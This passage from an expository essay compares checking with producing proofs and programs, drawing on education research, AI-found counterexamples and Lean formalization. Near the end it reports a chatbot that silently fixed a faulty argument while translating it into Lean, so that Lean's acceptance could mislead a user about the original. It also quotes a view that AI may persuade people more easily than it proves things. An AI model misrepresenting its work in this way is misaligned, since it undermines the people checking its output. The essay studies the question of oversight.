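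The division into two skills may also partly reflect the form of the tasks. Students judge and understand proofs by reading a finished text, but to construct a proof they have to write one. A student who reads mathematics fluently but has trouble putting an argument into words would do better at the first two tasks for reasons that have little to do with finding a proof.

### Reading to check and reading to understand

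Annie Selden, in a chapter of *New Directions for Mathematics Education Research on Proving*, edited by Weber and Savić (2025), says that checking a proof and understanding it seem to require somewhat different skills, with some overlap. A checker must not assume that the proof is correct, as a reader who wants to understand it does. Both have to know what the terms mean and work out why each line follows from earlier ones.

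Eye movements also suggest that reading a proof to understand it is similar to reading it to check it. When researchers asked experts and novices to read one proof to understand it and another to assess whether it was valid, the instructions made a negligible difference to how they read. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two readers can look back at the same line for different reasons, one to remember it and the other because they doubt it. Novices also may not know how to read differently when asked to check. The student MM in the Seldens' study, who accepted an argument because she found it easy to understand, may have been reading only to understand it.

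Reading a proof to understand it differs most clearly from checking it when the reader can't see why a step follows. A reader who has been told that the proof is correct can assume they have missed something and look for the reason. A checker has to decide whether they or the author missed something, which people taking a comprehension test never have to do.

Still, the grouping fits Selden and Selden's view that checking needs the same concepts as writing but less of the search for an approach.

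### What good checkers know

Sommerhoff, Ufer and Kollar (2016), in *Proof validation aspects and cognitive student prerequisites in undergraduate mathematics*, tested more directly what checking depends on. They gave 66 university students who had finished their first semester four arguments for one theorem and, two days later, four for another. Only one argument in each set was correct. The students believed fellow students had written the arguments.

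The first theorem was that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. In one of the faulty arguments, a student called Martin writes the numbers as a, a + 1 and a + 2 and multiplies them to get a³ + 3a² + 2a. He then adds the coefficients, 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, and concludes that the product is a multiple of 3 because 6 is.

Martin's algebra and the theorem are correct, but his unstated rule is false. The coefficients of a² + 2a add up to 3, yet when a is 2 the expression equals 8, which isn't a multiple of 3. Adding up the coefficients gives an expression's value when a is 1, so Martin had tested only one example, 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, without realizing it. Fewer than half the students (45.5%) rejected his argument.

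The students judged the four arguments for this theorem correctly 59.1% of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 86% on an argument that relied on examples to 23% on one with a faulty overall structure. They would have scored 75% by rejecting all four, since only one was a correct proof. They accepted the correct proof 82% of the time and rejected the faulty arguments 52% of the time. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is about 67%, which is better than guessing but still poor.

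Some students described what was wrong with an argument and then accepted it anyway. Sommerhoff and colleagues suggest that these students may have thought a similar argument could prove the theorem. Counting these answers as correct changed the results only slightly, so the students' main problem was not seeing the faults.

The students also took tests of six kinds of knowledge and ability that might help with checking:

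| Knowledge or ability | What it involves | Did it predict success at checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual knowledge | Knowing what definitions and theorems mean and how they connect | Yes |
| Procedural knowledge | Carrying out routine methods, such as solving equations | No |
| Strategic knowledge | Recognizing from the wording of a task which method might work | No |
| Problem solving | Solving puzzles that need no special mathematics | No |
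| Inferential reasoning | Working out what follows from given statements | No |
| Metacognitive awareness | Noticing and directing one's own thinking | Yes |

Conceptual knowledge and metacognitive awareness had effects of similar size. Conceptual knowledge helped most with the argument whose overall structure was wrong, as Selden and Selden's view would predict, and least with the one that relied on examples. It made a difference even though Sommerhoff and colleagues had chosen a theorem from elementary number theory so that a lack of advanced knowledge wouldn't hold anybody back.

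Neither strategic knowledge nor problem-solving skill predicted who would check proofs well. Writers use both to get started, so this result fits the idea that a checker doesn't have to search for an approach. Sommerhoff and colleagues conclude that checking might be a better introduction to proof than writing because it seems to have fewer prerequisites, but they add that this would need testing with actual teaching.

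However, a "no" in the table means only that the study didn't detect a relationship. The measure of strategic knowledge had just four questions and a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that scores contained no random error. Random error makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so a true correlation of 0.3 between strategic knowledge and checking would be expected to appear as about 0.23. With 66 students, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant. The study would have missed a relationship of this size more often than not.

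### Two papers that may share their students

In a later paper, *Undergraduate students' mathematical proof skills* (2025), the same researchers, Sommerhoff, Kollar and Ufer, give strategic knowledge a larger role. They measured the same kinds of knowledge and ability in 64 first-year students, but studied writing proofs as well as checking them. Mathematical knowledge, especially conceptual knowledge, was crucial to both tasks. They also concluded that researchers had underestimated the importance of strategic knowledge for handling proofs.

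The two findings on strategic knowledge don't necessarily conflict, because the 2016 result is about checking alone, while the later conclusion is about dealing with proofs in general. Both papers would be right if strategic knowledge matters a great deal for writing proofs but little for checking them. It could also matter for both, in which case the 2016 analysis could have failed to detect its effect on checking.

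The findings on metacognitive awareness are harder to reconcile. It predicted checking in the 2016 paper, but in the later paper neither it nor any other general ability was a significant predictor once the analysis accounted for mathematical knowledge. In groups this small, a moderate effect can easily be significant in one analysis but not in another. The evidence that checkers benefit from monitoring their own thinking is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they need conceptual knowledge.

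The two papers that agree about conceptual knowledge may describe many of the same students, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations. Their groups are almost the same size and at the same stage of their studies. Sommerhoff's 2017 dissertation, *The individual cognitive resources underlying students' mathematical argumentation and proof skills*, also links the papers because it relates the same six kinds of knowledge and ability to both writing and checking and includes Martin's argument. None of this proves that the data overlap.

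### Why the two skills go together

The strong relationship between writing and checking proofs doesn't show that a person must be able to write proofs to check them. The same relationship would appear if writing proofs required being able to check them, or if both skills depended on conceptual knowledge.

There is some evidence that people need to check proofs as they write them. In *Proof construction and in-process validation*, Kirsten and Greefrath (2023) followed 11 undergraduates as they constructed proofs and identified six ways they checked their own work: reviewing it, rating it, correcting errors, reassuring themselves, expressing doubts and making improvements. None of these helped automatically. Reviewing, for example, was effective when students used it to learn something new and looked at the structure or meaning of what they had written. Kirsten and Greefrath suggest that students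 struggle to write proofs partly because they check them badly.

If so, the two skills will be correlated even if nobody needs to write proofs in order to check them.

Writing and checking proofs could be strongly correlated without either skill depending on the other, if both depend on conceptual knowledge. Suppose conceptual knowledge has a correlation of 0.9 with each skill, and nothing else connects them. Writing and checking will then have a correlation of 0.81. Teaching somebody an approach to a proof would improve their writing but not their checking, while teaching them what the definitions mean would improve both. A researcher who had only the correlation between writing and checking couldn't tell this situation from one in which checking requires the ability to write.

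Researchers could compare students who have the same conceptual knowledge and see whether those who write better proofs also check proofs better. In the made-up example, they would not. But real tests measure conceptual knowledge imperfectly, so students with equal scores would still differ in what they knew. Those who knew more would tend to do better at both tasks, so writing and checking would still be somewhat related even if conceptual knowledge were the only link between them.

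Weber and Savić make a related criticism of earlier research on what people need to write proofs. In much of it, researchers closely observed a few people, saw a student lack some competence and fail to write a proof, and inferred that the lack caused the failure. Weber and Savić regard such causal claims as speculative and welcome Sommerhoff's work because it tests them on larger groups. Larger groups reduce the role of chance, but they don't establish causation. A student who works hard may learn more concepts and also practise checking more often, so researchers using a survey could mistake the effect of practice for the effect of concepts.

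An experiment that changes what students know provides better evidence. *Supporting Mathematical Argumentation and Proof Skills* (Sommerhoff, Kollar and Ufer, 2021) describes a course of four two-hour sessions that taught 45 students four things proof writing draws on: knowledge of the topic, knowledge of what counts as a proof, strategic knowledge and problem solving. One group studied them one at a time, the other studied them together, and both practised by writing proofs. Overall, the students made pronounced gains in these four areas, but the short-term effects on their proof writing were mixed at best.

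The experiment's test of what counts as a proof involved checking, because it asked students to judge four arguments and justify their verdicts. If that score rose along with the others, students may have become better at checking before they became better at writing. The experiment can't establish this firmly, because it had no untaught comparison group and used different questions before and after the course. But the results suggest that a few days of teaching can give students more of the knowledge that proofs require without enabling them to combine it into a proof of their own.

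A training experiment would be a more direct test. Half of a class could spend several weeks judging proofs while the other half spent the same time on something else, and then everyone could write proofs. If the first group wrote better ones, this would show that practice in checking helps with writing, but not that checking requires the ability to write, which is the claim at issue. Testing that would require teaching students to find approaches to proofs, without teaching them any new concepts, and seeing whether they became better at rejecting faulty arguments.

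### Finding a fault without repairing it

A person who can find a fault but can't repair it is evidence that one ability can exist without the other. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for both abilities in 16 students at a selective high school in Shanghai. Eight were very strong in mathematics, including six who had won prizes in a national competition. The other eight were average for the school. The students thought aloud while they examined flawed solutions, with no time limit.

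One task required two numbers, x₁ and x₂, to both be greater than 2. The flawed solution instead required their sum and product to both be greater than 4. Any two numbers greater than 2 meet these conditions, but so do 1 and 10, whose sum is 11 and product is 10. A student can find the fault by thinking of such a pair.

The pair doesn't show how to repair the solution. One way is to keep the requirement on the sum and replace the other with (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 2) > 0. This product is positive only if both numbers are above 2 or both are below it, and they can't both be below 2 if their sum is greater than 4. A student can understand the original mistake and still not think of subtracting 2 from each number.

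All eight of the strongest students found the fault in this task and wrote a correct solution. Of the eight average students, five found the fault but only three wrote a correct solution. In another task, five average students found the fault and two wrote a correct solution. So at least two average students in the first task, and at least three in the second, found the fault without writing a correct solution.

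The gap may be partly due to effort. Only one average student tried and failed to correct the first solution, and only two the second, so in each task at least one student who had found the fault never tried to repair it. But repairing a solution is usually easier than writing one from scratch, because much of the work is already done, so the gap between finding faults and writing whole solutions could be wider than these figures suggest.

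These students, along with KC, who rejected an argument for a theorem she couldn't prove, are evidence that checking doesn't take all the skill of writing. Checkers seem able to skip much of the search for an approach. They don't have to think of subtracting 2, or of sorting numbers by their remainders, if the author has already done so or if one counterexample is enough to reject the argument.

People checking a proof need to understand its concepts. Someone who doesn't know what makes a number a multiple of 3 can't test Martin's rule, however carefully they read. Checkers also have to supply the reasons an author leaves out, so strategic knowledge should matter more for checking when a proof omits more of them. Short arguments written for first-year students are not a good test of this.

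## Reading, debugging and writing programs

For students, checking a proof seems to require understanding the concepts it uses, but less searching for an approach than writing one. Programs offer another way to test this. Like a proof, a program can fail even when every line looks reasonable. But anyone can run a program to learn what it does with a particular input, without understanding the code. Researchers in computing education have tested students on reading programs, writing them and finding faults in them, often in the same exam.

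### One function and what each task demands

The Python function below should return the largest number in a list.

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

`best` holds the largest number so far and starts at 0. The function goes through the list and, whenever it finds a number greater than `best`, sets `best` to that number.

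Tracing means working out by hand what code does with a particular input. For the list 4, 9, 2, `best` goes from 0 to 4, then to 9, and stays there because 2 is smaller. To trace this, a student must know what each instruction does and keep track of the values, but doesn't need to know what the function is for.

Explaining code means saying what it does as a whole, for example "it finds the largest number in the list". A student who only says that the function sets `best` to 0 and then compares it with each number has described the lines accurately but not given their purpose. To write the function, a student has to think of keeping track of the largest number so far while going through the list, an idea that is already in the code for the reader.

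Debugging means finding and correcting a fault, usually after somebody has noticed a program misbehaving. Here the fault is that `best` starts at 0. No number in the list −5, −2, −9 is greater than 0, so the function returns 0, which isn't in the list. Starting `best` at the first number in the list would fix this. A checker must instead decide whether the function is correct without knowing whether it has a fault. Someone could correctly trace the function on 4, 9, 2 and explain its purpose, but still miss the fault and approve it.

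The code is translated from Java and comes from a real exam. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) analysed the answers. Students weren't told what the function was for, so the starting value was not a mistake in the exam. They had to work out what the code returned for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and for 20, −10, 6, −2, 0, and they earned an average of 32% of the marks. A correct version of `largest` would also return the right answers, 5 and 20, so even a student who got full marks would have seen no sign that the code fails on lists of only negative numbers.

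### Students who read code well and students who write it well

The 38 students in the study had just finished their first semester of programming. They averaged 77% on tracing code without loops, 48% on tracing code with loops (instructions that repeat), 40% on explaining code and 37% on writing it. So most of them found it hard to read code that was at all complex, and writing code was only slightly harder.

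Lopez and colleagues then tested how well the reading marks predicted the writing marks, after allowing for each student's mark on an essay question as a rough measure of general ability. Tracing loops accounted for 39% of the variation in writing marks, and explaining code accounted for 31%. Together they accounted for 46%, much less than their sum, because students who were good at one tended to be good at the other. Explaining therefore added only 7 percentage points to tracing's 39%, and tracing added 15 to explaining's 31%.

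Tracing loops alone predicted writing almost as well as both skills together. Several later papers give 15% and 7% as what each skill predicts alone, which wrongly suggests that the two skills predict little unless combined.

In 2009, Lister, Fidge and Teague repeated the comparison at another university with students who had learned Python (*Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*). They kept only the 146 students who had done well on three easier questions. These students traced three programs, explained four and wrote one, which had to find the items that occur exactly twice in a list. Of these students, 53% wrote a program with at most minor faults.

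| Reading tasks correct | Wrote a good answer, by tracing score | Wrote a good answer, by explaining score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (only three tracing tasks) | 70% of 56 students |
| 3 | 65% of 86 students | 55% of 47 students |
| 2 | 53% of 38 students | 33% of 27 students |
| 1 | 11% of 18 students | 27% of 11 students |
| 0 | 0% of 4 students | 20% of 5 students |

Many students could read programs well but not write them well, and few showed the reverse pattern. Of the 56 who explained all four programs, about 17 could not write a good one. These 17 are the closest programming parallel to KC, who rejected an argument for a theorem she couldn't prove. The comparison is imperfect. The program they had to write may have been harder than the ones they explained, one of which removes the negative numbers from a list. They also only had to say what the programs were for, whereas KC had to decide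 whether an argument worked.

Venables, Tan and Lister found a stronger relationship among 32 students at a third university in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*. Tracing and explaining marks together accounted for 66% of the variation in writing marks. They also predicted marks on the two writing tasks that needed loops better than marks on the remaining writing task did, accounting for 64% of the variation compared with 54%.

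Venables and colleagues warn that such figures depend heavily on the questions. One of their explaining tasks was three lines long:

```
c = b;
b = a;
a = c;
```

The code swaps the values of a and b, using c to keep the old value of b. Half the students got the lowest mark on it, although more than half got full marks on a longer piece of code that prints the largest of three numbers. Venables and colleagues found that explaining accounted for 19% to 46% of the variation, depending on which explaining and writing tasks they compared. A single exam is limited evidence of how closely the skills are related in general.

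They also argue that writing programs requires some skill at tracing, but that this skill alone is not enough. Of 12 students who traced more than half the programs correctly and explained both pieces of code, 10 did well on the writing tasks with loops. Of another 12 who traced equally well but didn't explain both, only 2 did. Everyone who explained both pieces also traced most of the programs correctly. With so few students, these results only suggest an order in which the skills develop.

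Neither 2009 paper claims that the order is strict. Lister and colleagues point to five students who did better at explaining than at tracing, and to one who wrote code well despite doing poorly at both. They think that students need a little skill at tracing and explaining before they can write code systematically, and that the three skills then improve together. Students have to read the code they write to see whether it does what they intended, so writing gives practice in reading.

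### More than 600 students

Raymond Lister co-wrote the 2008 paper and both replications, and all three groups of students were small for the models the researchers wanted to test. In *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (2022), Fowler, Smith and colleagues calculated that it would take 1,131 students to show that one arrow in the 2008 model, from tracing loops to writing, didn't belong. They simplified the model to four skills (tracing, explaining, writing and putting jumbled lines of code in order) and tested it on more than 600 students who took four exams in an introductory Python course at the University of Illinois.

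These students could run code during the exams, which would have made ordinary tracing questions pointless. Most of the tracing questions therefore showed a program with a missing value and the output it should produce, and the student had to supply the value.

Fowler and colleagues compared all 151 models that link the four skills so that writing depends on the others and not the reverse. The original hierarchy ranked 112th on the first exam, 9th on the second, 18th on the third and 125th on the last. Some models that differed from it by a single link were among the best on one exam, but no model was among the best on more than one. The skills were so closely related that small differences between exams were enough to change which model ranked first.

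Fowler and colleagues conclude that exam marks can show which skills go together, but not which one students learn first or should learn first. They propose teaching the skills in different orders and comparing the results, although there are 24 possible orders for the four skills. Their study strengthens the evidence that good readers of code tend to be good writers, but weakens the case that reading has to come first, since several other arrangements of the skills fit the data equally well.

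### Whether some students write better than they trace

Some students do better at writing a program than at tracing one, which suggests that reading doesn't always come first. In *Tracing vs. Writing Code*, Harrington and Cheng (2018) gave two exam papers to students in a later course, on data structures, with half the class taking each paper. The program that students had to trace on one paper solved the writing question on the other. Among students whose two marks differed, the better mark was as likely to be for writing as for tracing.

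This design avoids a weakness of the earlier studies, which compared reading one program with writing a different one. It is much like the two-theorem design for comparing how well students write and check proofs.

Pelchen, Mathieson and Lister, in *On the Evidence for a Learning Hierarchy in Data Structures Exams*, nevertheless think the tasks may have been mismatched in difficulty. Turning a written program into a tracing question requires choosing an input, and an awkward input can make even simple code hard to trace. They also point out that half the marks Harrington and Cheng counted as tracing were for naming the function and explaining what it did.

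Their own exam, taken by 278 students, shows how a mismatch in the difficulty of the code can reverse the usual pattern. One question asked students to trace a function that calls itself, and another asked them to explain a loop that adds up a list of numbers. Among those who got exactly one of the two right, 76 explained the loop correctly and 25 traced the function correctly. The result doesn't imply that explaining comes before tracing, because the function was much harder code than the loop.

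The reply shows that mismatched questions can cause a reversal, but not that they caused the one Harrington and Cheng found. Pelchen and colleagues had no writing question in their exam, so they couldn't compare writing with tracing. They say that researchers need "Goldilocks" questions, neither too hard nor too easy for the students, and they anticipate the objection that the hierarchy then exists only in data that confirm it. They answer that Newton's laws also hold only under certain conditions. But physicists can say what those conditions are before they measure anything. Harrington and Cheng tried to do something similar by using the same program for both tasks, and nobody has yet shown a better way to match the difficulty.

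Differences in marking may also explain part of the reversal. A student who loses count once while tracing a program gives the wrong output, but markers often forgive small slips in a written program, as Lister and colleagues did. Readers also can't choose the method, so some people may be able to write a correct program for a task but struggle to follow a different correct program for it.

### Finding faults

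Explaining and tracing usually involve working code. Debugging is closer to checking, and the evidence on it gives less support to the view that checking is easier. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) cites two studies suggesting that good debuggers are usually good programmers, but that the reverse is not always true. Ahmadzadeh, Elliman and Higgins (2005) found that many students with a good understanding of programming couldn't debug effectively. Fitzgerald and colleagues (2008) gave 21 students at seven colleges and universities both a programming task and a debugging task.

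These studies found few people who debug well but program badly, though we would expect many if finding faults took less skill than writing programs. Difficulty with repairs can't be the reason, since Fitzgerald's students found only 70% of the faults but fixed 97% of those they found. By contrast, some of the Shanghai students found a fault in a mathematical solution but didn't correct it. In code, a repair is often as small as changing the starting value of `best`, and rerunning the program gives quick evidence of whether the change worked.

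Still, the overlap between good programmers and good debuggers depends on the cutoffs researchers choose. If it takes more skill to count as a good debugger than as a good programmer, nearly all good debuggers will be good programmers and many good programmers will be poor debuggers, even if both tasks use exactly the same skill. The pattern is therefore better evidence that programming skill doesn't guarantee debugging skill than that debugging is inherently harder.

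Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly review earlier research in *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging* and conclude that a debugger needs both an understanding of the program and a good method. They cite an early review by Ducasse and Emde that lists seven kinds of knowledge people use to locate faults, four of which concern understanding the program. The method is much like an experiment. The debugger notices a failure, proposes a cause, tests the proposal and revises it until it explains the failure, then makes a correction and checks that it worked.

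Without such a method, a student who sees `largest` return 0 for −5, −2, −9 might guess that the comparison is backwards and change `>` to `<`. The function would then return −9, which is in the list, and the student might stop there. But −9 is the smallest number, and for 4, 9, 2 the function would now return 0. *Debugging* (2008), an analysis of novices' strategies, describes students who noticed errors because the code "just didn't look right", and others who introduced new faults as they worked. A sense of what looks right can help an experienced reader, but Whalley and colleagues also report research in which novices removed correct code because it looked suspicious.

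How well people debug a program also depends heavily on who wrote it. Whalley and colleagues say that the good programmers who debugged badly in the 2005 study didn't understand how the program was organised, and that the students attributed their difficulty to other people having written it. Michaeli and Romeike (2019) observe that studies comparing novices with experts have tested debugging on other people's code, where understanding the program is a larger part of the job. The results may therefore underestimate how well programmers debug their own work. But people who oversee an AI system check code they didn't write, so these studies test the case that is relevant to them.

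Students in these studies also usually know that there is a fault to find. Whalley and colleagues gave three students faulty programs together with test cases that revealed the faults. In the exam that Lopez and colleagues analysed, students had to explain why a program sometimes stopped with a particular error. They averaged 25% on that question and a similar one, compared with 37% on writing code and 66% on spotting syntax errors. The marks aren't directly comparable, because the two questions also tested a topic that the writing tasks didn't need. But they show that syntax errors are much easier for students to find than faults that appear only in certain circumstances, even when they have been told the symptom.

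A reviewer of AI-written code often has no warning that the code contains a fault. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) reports on students who worked with AI-generated code in which researchers had inserted faults. The students said this code was harder to understand than their own. They were much more likely to resolve an inserted fault immediately than one the AI had made, with a success rate of 90% for inserted faults in one comparison.

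The study suggests that this is because an inserted fault sits in code that is otherwise nearly right, which made students more willing to edit it. The AI's own faults more often came with a mismatch between the program and what the student had asked for, and students tended to respond by asking the AI again. If this explanation is right, success at repairing inserted faults will overstate how well people deal with the faults they meet in practice. Asking again may produce a better program, but the student still has to judge whether it is better.

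### Knowing what a program is for

Students who write code well can usually read it, and some students can read code they couldn't have written. Neither finding shows that these students could certify the code as correct. It is hard to tell from the exams whether they could, because the exams generally give marks for recognising what a programmer meant to do.

One of Pelchen and colleagues' own questions illustrates the difference. It shows a function that goes through a list, swaps neighbouring numbers in the wrong order, and records whether it made a swap. In the exam, 70% of the students gave the accepted answer, that the function sorts the list. This was the highest share for any of the exam's explaining questions.

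The function as printed in the paper does not sort the list, and a misplaced declaration would also stop it from compiling. This kind of sort has to keep going through the list until a pass makes no swaps. The printed code reverses the condition and repeats only if a pass made *no* swaps. Given 3, 2, 1, it swaps 3 with 2 and then 3 with 1, and stops with the list at 2, 1, 3. If the list is already in order, it never makes a swap, so it never stops.

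The students weren't wrong to say that it sorts. The exam instructions were to ignore whether the code would compile and work out what it was meant to do, not to judge the programmer's ability. A student could earn the mark by recognising a familiar sorting method, even without looking at the last condition. But a reviewer who read the function that way would have approved a program that fails on nearly every list. A reader needs to know that the function should sort, or they have no reason to object to 2, 1, 3. But knowing this can also hide the fault, if the reader sees the familiar method and stops reading.

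Tracing would have revealed this fault on almost any list, but the one in `largest` appears only if someone thinks to try a list of negative numbers. Automated tests have the same limit, because somebody has to think of the cases. The alternative is a proof that covers every list. In the repaired function, `best` starts as the first number, and after each step it is the largest number so far, so at the end it is the largest in the list. A reader who can't follow this small proof can rely only on the lists they tried.

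Even a complete argument that a program is correct needs a clear statement of what the program should do. The repaired `largest` has no first number to start from if the list is empty, and its description doesn't specify what should happen then. In the exam that Venables and colleagues used, students had to write a program that calculates speeding fines from a table. For a first offence, the table gives a fine of $105 at 101 to 120 km/h and $160 above 121, which leaves out a driver doing exactly 121. The model answer charges that driver $160. This is probably what the examiners wanted, but a checker can't establish that from the code, however well they understand it.

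## Solutions that are built to be checked

Anyone checking the repaired `largest` has to work out that `best` always holds the largest number seen so far. The programmer could have written this beside the loop, so that the reader only had to confirm it. Producers can often help checkers in this way. In the best cases they supply a certificate, which lets the checker confirm the result without knowing how they reached it.

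### Factors and primes

The factors 89 and 97 are a certificate that 8,633 is not prime, because anyone can confirm them with one multiplication.

Primes have certificates too, but seeing why they work takes more knowledge. We can show that 257 is prime by starting with 3 and squaring it seven times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 257. The results are 9, 81, 136, 249, 64, 241 and 256. Because the last result is 256, the powers of 3 must leave 256 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with 257. These remainders must therefore be all the numbers from 1 to 256, so none of those numbers except 1 divides 257.

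For a number as small as 257, dividing by the six primes up to 13 is quicker than checking the certificate. Trial division would be hopeless for a prime with hundreds of digits, while certificates of a similar kind still work. But a person who can only multiply and divide could do all seven squarings without knowing why they show that 257 is prime. The check relies on number theory that the checker has to understand or take on trust.

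### A counterexample to compute

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample using the AI model Claude Fable, as Monash Lens reports in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's rates of change determine a quantity called its Jacobian determinant. Wherever this isn't zero, inputs very close together have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two inputs have the same output, however far apart they are.

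Alpöge's map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The checker first shows that two different points, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), have the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. To calculate the determinant, the checker then works out how fast each output changes with each input. This gives nine polynomials, which combine into a sum of six products, and everything cancels except −2.

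Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A computer makes it even quicker. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

Finding the map was much harder. Tao points out that the determinant of a map like this could have more than a thousand terms besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. (He gives the number as 1,299, but his formula gives 1,329.) The map has far fewer coefficients to adjust, so he thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

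A student who has taken multivariable calculus could confirm that the conjecture is false, which makes this one of the best examples of a check that requires less competence than the solution. But the check doesn't explain why the map works. Tao wrote his post to find out, and one step in his explanation still looks like a miracle to him. The certificate was also possible only because the conjecture was false, since no list of points could have shown that it was true.

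### A disproof that experts had to read

Some disproofs can't be checked with such a simple computation. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. He conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of such pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model's proof shows that for some ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

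The only way to check this result is to follow the argument. No single set of points can establish it, because the claim is about what happens as n grows without limit. The growth is also far too slow to observe. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) works out one version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That version guarantees two pairs per point only when the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

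Erdős had used a square grid, whose points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. The model replaced these numbers with a series of richer number systems and found many numbers of size exactly 1 in each. Adding one of these to a point moves the point by 1 unit, so a set that contains enough of the shifted points has many pairs 1 unit apart. The checker has to confirm that the series never ends and that the count of numbers of size 1 grows fast enough from one system to the next, which requires algebraic number theory.

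Nine outside mathematicians checked the disproof and wrote a shorter version. OpenAI asked one of them, Daniel Litt, because he knew the number theory involved, and he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal for work in other areas, writes that he lacks the background to assess the disproof in detail. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of the problem. So the checkers needed to know the tools used in the disproof, but not the history of the problem.

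Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went fairly smoothly because the final argument can be written in a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. If it had been a bit longer, he says, people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. The group also improved the proof. Will Sawin, for example, saw that one prime number could replace many that the model had used.

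Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. She thinks they had no reason to look. If she is right, checking this proof took about as much skill as producing it. But another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed, and he warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete. Nobody can now test Wood's belief, since the experts have seen the answer. She also expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

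### What Lean checks

A program can check the steps of an argument in place of a person. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales describes Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. The user writes a statement and a proof in Lean's formal language, and the software checks whether each step follows by fixed rules of logic. A step can use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in a shared library.

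Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that authors writing for people skip obvious steps, whereas a Lean proof must include every one. Every warrant must therefore be stated, and a false one won't pass Lean's check, however plausible it is. Writing formal proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, according to Hales, AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

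People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Argument (d), from Selden and Selden's study, was supposed to prove that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is, but it proved the converse. The two statements look like this in Lean:

```
theorem wanted   (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n ^ 2) : 3 ∣ n
theorem converse (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n) : 3 ∣ n ^ 2
```

The bar means "divides". The proof may assume what follows `h :` and must prove the statement at the end of the line. Lean would reject (d) as a proof of `wanted`, because the false start doesn't follow from the assumption. If the file contained only `converse`, a formal version of (d) would pass, and a person would have to notice that `converse` was the wrong theorem.

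Reading a one-line statement is much less work than checking a proof, but it takes the skill that Selden and Selden tested by asking students to turn informal statements into formal logic. The students succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten. Real theorems also depend on definitions, and a mistake in a definition can change what the theorem means. A person checking the statement therefore needs conceptual knowledge, though they don't need to know how anyone found the proof.

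A successful Lean check also doesn't show that the written version of a proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot was supposed to translate the argument into Lean, but it found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

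Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the theorem is proved either way, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate can't rely on Lean having checked it.

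### Fifteen thousand pages

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote its proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had formalized the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days.

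The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record, about one every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. According to *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026), the theorem is true but the proof was wrong.

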